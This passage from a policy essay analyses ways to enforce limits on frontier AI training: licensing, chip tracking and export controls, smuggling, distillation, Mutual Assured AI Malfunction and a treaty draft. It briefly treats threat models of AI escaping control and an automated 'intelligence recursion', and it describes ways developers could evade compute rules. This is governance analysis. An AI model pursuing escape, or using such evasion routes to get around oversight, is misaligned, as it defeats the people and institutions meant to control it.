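The objection is strongest against a licence meant to stop anyone from ever gaining a particular AI capability. Licensing could still slow the largest training runs at any given time, which produce new dangers first and are hardest to hide. Even a two-year delay could be valuable if researchers used it to improve containment or defences, but otherwise licensing would mostly postpone the problem.

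### Large companies and captured regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to concentrate the industry. If only a few companies can build the best models, thousands of apps will depend on each model and share its security flaws. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, because they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

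A high threshold would limit the damage to competition. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP run costs $48 million in computing alone, so a small start-up could not afford it with or without a licence. But if an application cost $5 million, it would add about 10 percent to the computing bill for that run and only 0.5 percent for a $1 billion run, giving the largest companies an advantage over new rivals. A fee that rose with the size of the run could offset some of this advantage, but it would not help a newcomer without lawyers or safety staff to prepare the application.

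Strict rules also have support from outside the companies that would benefit from them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for mandatory standards set by the government rather than AI companies (ARI, 2026). This weakens the claim that licensing is an industry scheme, but an agency that starts with public support can still come to depend on the companies it regulates. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let outsiders notice if that happened.

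### Free speech and slow rulemaking

A developer might challenge a training licence in court as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a district court treated encryption software as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version written for machines rather than human readers. Weights seem closer to object code, but the case is not binding precedent and the question remains open.

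Even if training counts as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission that comes with procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court required such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, where it said the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there. Applying that rule to training runs would move the burden of proof back to the government, much as in Anthropic's draft, which could defeat part of licensing's purpose. Congress could reduce this risk by licensing the operation of large computing clusters, since Mark and Scher consider hardware outside the First Amendment.

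Congress would also have to authorize licensing before any agency could require it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so the Commerce Department could not safely rely on its existing powers to create a licensing system. Mark and Scher regard slow rulemaking procedures as the main legal obstacle to licensing. They are less concerned about due process, provided the law makes clear when a developer becomes entitled to build a model.

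### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate by company characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing. They think a threshold in FLOP is becoming hard to define because it is unclear whether the count should include the computation used to generate training data, or the part of a run that failed and had to start again. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them under the limit. If a regulated model designs a much more efficient successor, the successor might also fall below the threshold even though it is more dangerous.

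A model's size is an unreliable guide to its ability. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 1047.

These are good arguments for supervising large developers as a whole, including their small experiments and security, but less convincing arguments against licensing individual training runs. A regulator that could only approve or reject a company would have to shut down the whole business to stop one project. An annual spending test could also miss a new company until its first large run was well under way. Lawmakers could combine the approaches by requiring every company above a spending threshold to register and admit inspectors, and requiring any developer to get approval before a run that is very large or uses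 a substantially new method. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse particular requirements, but say their structure is compatible with strict ones.

### What enforcement requires and how it fails

A licensing office needs people who can find the weak points in a safety case, and enough computing power to run its own tests. Smith thinks speed may matter most. Suppose an office receives 30 applications a year but can review only 10. If developers must wait for a decision before starting a training run, the backlog grows by 20 a year, and developers with safe plans will press Congress to weaken the law. If applications succeed automatically after a deadline, 20 runs a year go ahead without a proper review.

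The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this problem in a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every frontier model on time. The institute also warns about vague terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the incidents it covers still have no settled definition. If a licence required a developer to stop after a "critical" incident, the same uncertainty could let the developer argue for days about whether to stop.

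A developer could also get a licence for one training run and carry out a larger one. Inspectors can detect this if they have chip logs that the developer cannot alter. If a developer never applies, officials have no licence to suspend and no inspectors on site. Unless they know where the chips are, the developer faces only the threat of a penalty afterwards.

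## Controls on chips and computing capacity

A developer that ignores a ban or never applies for a licence still needs chips. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the illustrative 100-day training run would take 1,000 days. The delay would be the same however rich the developer is and however safe it believes the model to be, so controls on chips avoid two of the main weaknesses of penalties.

Chip controls still depend on compliance, but mainly by the companies that make, ship or rent out chips, which have much less to gain than developers from breaking the rules. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 chips sell for $300 million. If the seller faced a 10 percent chance of punishment, a fine of just over $3 billion would deter the sale even if the whole price were profit. Deterring the developer at the same odds would take a fine of more than $400 billion, because the training run is worth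 $40 billion to it. The developer's wealth still matters somewhat, because the developer could offer a smuggler far more than the normal price.

### Few makers and large data centres

A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Barnett points out that these factories depend on a few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a secret chip industry is unlikely to appear soon. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

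In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because engineers can build locks into them. Most modern phones already accept only approved operating systems, and owners can disable a stolen one.

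Rapid growth in chip sales helps a government that starts tracking chips late. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for three years and no chips wore out, chips sold before today would provide about 6 percent of the total computing power, and officials who recorded every sale from now on would have tracked the rest. But Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips also matters, because a small share of a very large stock may be enough for a dangerous run.

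### From the factory to the training run

A state can intervene at several points between the manufacture of AI chips and their use in training a model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how close many of the possible measures were to being usable. A high rating means that there are no technical hurdles, a medium rating means that real use would take significant effort, and a low rating means that no working prototype exists.

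| Control | Status in December 2026 | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments from chip makers | Proposal | High |
| Export licences | In force in the United States | Not rated |
| Gathering chips in registered data centres | Proposal; the US reporting order of 2023 is no longer in force | Medium |
| Checks on people who use chips remotely | A condition of some US export licences | Not rated |
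| Location checks built into chips | One option in a bill before Congress | Low |
| Monitoring use at the data centre | Proposal | High |
| Monitoring use through the chip itself | Proposal | Low |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a global chip registry with checks on buyers and limits on FLOP built into the hardware. It compares this to income tax, which employers withhold from wages before workers can spend the money, and audits then catch what employers missed.

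Customer checks matter because a developer can rent chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. A provider that knows who its customers are and how much each one rents can notice when a customer is preparing a large training run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such checks just to enforce its existing chip policies.

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to go there and back. Delays only make the chip seem farther away, so it cannot seem closer than it is unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it.

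The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. It is one of three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, has not confirmed this.

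The Chip Security Act may require less than its name suggests, because it would accept company attestations or facility inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill's chances improved on December 3, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

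Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal whether they are training a model or running one. During training, thousands of chips exchange results after every batch of data, which produces heavy, regular traffic. When a company runs a model for customers, small groups of chips usually work independently, and demand rises and falls during the day. Network traffic and power use could therefore give inspectors some indication of how chips are being used, without anyone's data being read. The difference is becoming less clear, though, because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt a task many times and then adjusting its weights, and the attempts look much like ordinary use.

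Aguirre suggests a more direct control, in which a chip performs only a limited number of operations before it needs new permission. If the chips in the illustrative run needed permission every week, a regulator could stop the run by withholding permission, and the developer could do at most another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP before the chips stopped. Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme, which seems to conflict with the low rating for monitoring built into chips. This may be partly because a lock good enough for a law-abiding company could fail against a government with time to take the chip apart.

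### US export rules in 2025 and 2026

Export licences are the most developed of these controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for chips and for the weights of some closed models |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it will not enforce that rule |
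| January 2026 | The department begins to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access from China, adds five countries and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 change allowed applications to export chips with performance up to that of Nvidia's H200. Under the Federal Register conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of those to American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* casts doubt on whether the department has the staff or legal reach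 to enforce such conditions inside China.

The November rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to "significant" computing power. The limit is 12 million on an official scale of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are as fast as the chips in the illustrative run. A customer just below the limit would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Networked data centres that share work count as one, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

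The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to prevent companies from getting around existing limits while promoting American technology abroad for legitimate business.

These rules were written to limit what China can do, so they are a poor guide to how well compute controls would stop dangerous training runs in general. They don't limit how many chips an American developer can buy for use in the United States.

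### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

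Other evidence also suggests a large trade in smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the same two years. These estimates probably rely on some of the same cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

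At the median estimate, the smuggled chips could in principle carry out 66 of the illustrative runs at once, though many are presumably scattered among small owners who could not easily combine them. The controls have made computing power in China scarcer and more expensive but have not kept it out. The January 2026 rule could allow a million chips, which would exceed the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, since an H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. A government's licensing decisions can therefore matter as much as smuggling.

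*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have brought four federal cases since 2025 over the use of shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. These cases cover less than 5 percent of the median estimate of smuggling, which is about $20 billion at $30,000 per H100-equivalent.

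The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler that made $30 million on a $100 million shipment could owe $200 million, which would deter a solvent company if the chance of punishment were above 15 percent. But a shell company with no assets cannot pay the fine, and its owners may live where American police cannot arrest them.

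The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Officials are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government confirmed a criminal investigation 17 months later, in November 2026 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Five of the illustrative runs could be completed in that time. The Justice and Commerce Departments have said they will pursue criminal action if investigators establish violations (Open Magazine, *US Vows Legal Action Against Megaspeed in Chip Probe*, 2026).

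Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The November rule on remote access may therefore matter as much as better border checks.

### How governments could lose control of compute

Barnett lists 15 ways it could become impossible for governments to restrain AI development, even if they wanted to. Some are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a war between the United States and China. The table shows four of the technical ones.

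| Problem | Effect | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips | A developer can assemble enough of them for a large run | With difficulty |
| Distributed training | Small clusters in different places can work together as a large one | With difficulty |
| Algorithmic progress | A dangerous model takes fewer operations to train | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model already exists | Controls on training come too late | Almost impossible |

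Developers could avoid a registry that covers only large clusters by distributing training across small ones. If owners of fewer than 1,000 chips don't have to register, 20 unregistered clusters of 500 chips could together have as much computing power as the illustrative data centre. Training would be slower because data travels more slowly between sites, but developers keep publishing ways to reduce the delay. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which owners must register, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would bring more innocent users under surveillance.

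If a dangerous model exists, officials may struggle to find every copy, even inside the company that built it. Ordinary training leaves many copies because developers spread the weights across many chips and regularly save partly trained versions.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how efficient training must become before controls stop working. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring now, while it is fairly cheap. His argument is persuasive for record-keeping, which would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. It is much weaker for expensive restrictions, because the same uncertainty could be used to justify almost any restriction.

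### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress is the biggest problem for a rule based on FLOP. The table assumes that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that chips are as fast as those in the illustrative run. It uses the lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

| Years from now | FLOP needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Chips for a 100-day run | FLOP needed if it falls 60-fold a year | Chips for a 100-day run |
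|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 480 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for 13 days |

After three years at the slower rate, the run would still need about 1,100 chips, which a good registry might find. At the faster rate, one person with one chip could finish it in two weeks, and no system of chip controls could prevent that. The faster case is extreme because it assumes that the highest estimate is correct and that progress continues at that pace until training is 216,000 times as efficient. Limits on large runs might also slow progress by preventing experiments that require such runs.

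Officials would have to lower a limit such as the 10^25 FLOP in the Sanders-Casar pause by about 9 percent a month to keep up with gains in training efficiency at the slower rate, or by 29 percent a month at the faster one. No legislature could pass amendments that quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose letting regulators change the limit, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act. Regulators could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests with less computation. But they would learn of the improvement only after someone had trained the more efficient model, and a developer could keep a better method secret.

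### Distillation

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers, often including worked solutions, and training its own model to produce similar ones. If distillation let a developer match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 FLOP, it would save as much computation as two years of algorithmic progress at the slower rate.

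In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. One unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the smuggling estimates better, because a developer still needs chips to train and run a distilled model.

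Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is mainly a problem when a government restricts its rivals' chips but allows its own developers to continue. The restricted companies can close part of the gap by using the models those developers sell. Distillation is less of a threat to a limit that binds everyone, since no one can copy an ability from a model that nobody has trained. Lawmakers could count the computing used to train the stronger model towards the limit, but officials would have to find out where a developer's data came from. AI companies can also look for customers who collect unusually large numbers of answers, though this somewhat hinders researchers who do so for legitimate reasons.

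### Restrictions on research

If officials cannot lower a threshold fast enough, they could try to slow the research that makes it outdated. Suppose restrictions cut the rate of progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. It would then take nearly six years, instead of about two, before a 10^25 FLOP run could produce an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

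He would aim them at work that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training. Officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a secret project might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rate the tracking of researchers as technically ready but give a medium rating to defining and prohibiting the dangerous research.

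It is hard to define which research to restrict, because a discovery that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a harmless medical one. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the publication of algorithms, so American courts might strike down a ban on it. Interviews with scientists would achieve little if AI systems did the research. Officials would then have to monitor the chips running those systems, and running them may take far fewer chips than training does.

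Restricting research is the weakest part of the case for compute controls, but without such restrictions a compute threshold may work for only a few years.

### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

Aguirre argues that controls would burden only a few large companies. Most people would not notice such a system at first. Chips could report how much computation they were doing without giving officials access to data or models, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. His plan would require developers to report models above 10^25 FLOP and forbid any above 10^27.

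He acknowledges that it would cover more people as chips became faster, perhaps even people who own a single processor. Falling thresholds would have the same effect. At $2 per chip per hour, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $5 million, an amount a university or hospital might spend on a research project. The 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in the second year of the faster case costs about $39,000. Monitoring such small runs would come close to the draconian surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

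Controls would also concentrate power. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and start-ups would depend on a few large companies, some of which compete with them. If chips needed regular permission to work, whoever issued it could shut down the computers of a critic or of a foreign country's hospitals. An independent court and a published record of refusals would reduce that danger, but they would be hard to establish across borders.

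Barnett, Scher and Abecassis acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international government authority over AI. They reply that controlling dangerous models after someone has built them would be much more invasive, if it were possible at all. This argument is strong if such models are likely, but it will do little to persuade people who think they are unlikely, and who would still share the burdens of the measures.

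The loss to society depends on the type of control. A cap on training would let people keep using existing models, so they would lose only future improvements. A moratorium on making new AI chips, another plan in the same paper, would also limit how many people could use today's models. But rival governments could check compliance more easily, because a chip factory is very hard to hide.

### What enforcement requires and how it fails

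Officials need records of how many chips each factory makes and who buys them, inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre and judge what they are used for, and the power to cut off supply or stop a training run. Export controls show how easily a state can fail to enforce such limits. Dennis describes the agency that polices American chip exports as having a budget that is a fraction of the money in the smuggling trade. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that institutions already on a government blacklist bought the chips.

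Having few suppliers makes chips easier to track, but it also makes officials depend on companies that profit from selling them. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on, and the Justice Department later took over the case. Officials need their own records because a seller has little reason to look closely at a customer that spends billions of dollars.

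Small gaps in tracking chips matter because the industry is so large. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If officials lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing chips could run two of the illustrative runs at once.

Compute controls can also come too late. Refusing to sell more chips does not stop a developer that already owns enough of them, as the leading developers do. To stop such a developer, officials need inspectors at the data centre, a lock built into the chips or the ability to cut the power. They have none of these in another country unless its government cooperates.

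## Developers and governments beyond the law's reach

Fines, bans, licences and chip rules work only if officials can enter a data centre, seize money or arrest someone, and most of those powers end at the border. If a company trains a dangerous model abroad, the United States can fine it only through assets and customers within reach of American courts, and can imprison its executives only if another country hands them over. No court can imprison a foreign government, and few can make one pay. Other governments can offer it something in return for stopping, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or use force. A ban or licensing rule binds a foreign government only if it agrees, which in practice means a treaty.

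Sanctions work much like fines, so Becker's condition applies to them too. Suppose a government with a $20 trillion economy thinks that leading the world in AI is worth $10 trillion. Sanctions that cut its output by 2 percent for five years would cost it $2 trillion, too little to deter it even if they were certain. The same sanctions would cost a country with a $500 billion economy $50 billion. If that country expected to gain only $10 billion by hosting a foreign developer, a chance of sanctions above 20 percent would be enough to deter it. Sanctions are therefore more promising against small host countries than against a great power that wants the model for itself. Their overall record is modest. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases and counted about a third as at least partly successful, and some scholars think even that is too generous.

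### Whether strict rules push developers abroad

A developer facing a ban at home could afford to leave, since the chips for the illustrative run cost $300 million, less than 1 percent of what the run is worth. But no country has yet banned frontier training, so there is little direct evidence on whether developers would leave.

The closest case may be bitcoin mining, in which companies fill warehouses with specialised chips to earn new coins. China's 2021 ban moved much of the industry and drove some of it underground, but it set back mining worldwide by only about half a year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's mining at 46 percent that April and roughly zero in July. The American share rose from 17 to 35 percent by the end of August, partly because miners shipped their machines abroad and partly because the world total had shrunk. By September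 China's share was back to about 22 percent, apparently because some miners had resumed in secret.

Milder rules seem to have much weaker effects. A 2017 research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental regulation had only a small effect on where companies built their plants, though the effect was larger in industries that use a lot of energy, as AI does. A licence that adds a few percent to the cost of a run is more like a pollution rule than like China's ban.

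AI work can also move abroad while the staff stay at home. Chinese companies responded to American chip controls partly by renting restricted chips in other countries. They did this to get around a shortage, but a developer could do the same to avoid a safety rule.

Bitcoin miners could take their chips with them, but a frontier developer leaving the United States might need export licences for its chips, and would need a host with enough electricity and researchers willing to move. Barnett is particularly worried that researchers could move to states that refuse to let anyone track their work. So a ban would probably push some development abroad, and the country that controls the supply of chips is best able to limit this.

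Even if no developers moved abroad, foreign rivals would carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

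### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might give its owner overwhelming power, rather than wait for a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

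The threat is a series of escalating attacks. A government might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres or power plants, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. To know when one has begun, each government has to track the other's chips, data centres and researchers, at first by spying and later, if both agree, through inspections.

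Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give two reasons to believe the threat. First, a government has a great deal to lose by doing nothing if it expects a rival's superintelligence to dominate it or to escape everyone's control. Second, it would have opportunities to act, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a strong state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

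MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Tan points out that a country attacked with nuclear weapons can still strike back, whereas the loser of a race to AGI could not. Under MAIM, the threatened country acts before its rival finishes, so it needs to know how close the rival is but doesn't need to be able to retaliate afterwards.

### Unclear triggers and poor visibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the proposed trigger comes too late. According to its *Refining MAIM* (2025), fully automated research is about the last moment anyone could react, and companies will approach it gradually. A government could give AI a little more of the work each month without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

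Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. If verbal warnings don't work, a small act of sabotage can show where the line is.

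The comparison is not very reassuring, because a power grid failure is obvious, while few outsiders can tell how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing. The gradual version may already be under way. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress to the company's own use of AI, and no government is known to have responded with sabotage.

Spies could also misjudge a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it is racing ahead, and trigger an attack. Analysts could also miss a real breakthrough that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had taken far less money and infrastructure than competing American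 models.

Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish work it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That's true, but it supports inspections more than threats.

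Barnett and Scher point out that under MAIM, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. A regulator that made good security a condition of a licence would unintentionally undermine MAIM.

### Sabotage that only delays

Even a well-aimed attack might not stop a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a determined government could disperse its training across many sites, move data centres underground or rebuild what it lost.

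This is a serious weakness because the threat works mainly by denying the rival the benefits of success. Suppose a government values success at $10 trillion and the project costs $500 billion. The project is not worth its cost only if sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of ruining it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, make the related point that a government loses its programme whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, so it may as well carry on.

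Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping the rival. Attacks and the threat of them would make the rival spend money on defences, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. They seem right that this would buy time, but a threat that only slows a project is weak protection against a catastrophe. MAIM would also become more dangerous if defences against hacking improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone.

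Missile strikes could start a war. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on American data centres would therefore risk nuclear retaliation. That leader might prefer to risk American domination instead. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the AI race itself for this danger and say that agreed steps and clear communication would reduce it.

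Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates the odds that deterrence would work, assuming the United States is in the lead. It gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that deterrence depends on all three happening.

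Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry, partly so that conflict would not disrupt American progress. These measures might prevent a war, but they would not stop a dangerous training run in either country.

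### A treaty that limits training

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the chips and large data centres that frontier training needs. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted a treaty on that basis. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The last column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, would take to reach each limit at the efficiency of the illustrative run.

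| Training | Rule | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods | 5 years |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | 6 months |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 5 years |

These limits are very strict. The illustrative run is about 35 times the prohibited level, and even DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at ten times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous and algorithms keep improving.

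Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and owners of larger groups of chips would have to move them into monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and monitoring built into the chips would later replace some of their work. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

The need to prove what a model could do weakens bans on superintelligence. Under one clause, the coalition would avoid this by presuming that any unauthorised run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence.

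If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would start with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The treaty therefore ultimately relies, much like MAIM, on a threat of sabotage or force. The treaty's advantage is that inspectors could measure the offence, even before a dangerous model existed.

Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to last until researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe, which could take decades. They accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, delay useful technology, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

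Barnett, whose own plan builds on this draft, argues that such a treaty would probably fail without credible enforcement. Governments have to believe that others will detect violations and respond to them. In extreme cases the response might have to be military, and leaders may be unwilling to commit to that in advance. He offers the counterargument that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against another country's. This is plausible in the first years of a treaty, but less so after ten uneventful years or if the violator has nuclear weapons.

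### Three weapons treaties

Governments have tried to ban or contain biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, with quite different results.

| Treaty, with the year it took effect | Inspections | A serious breach | How outsiders learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
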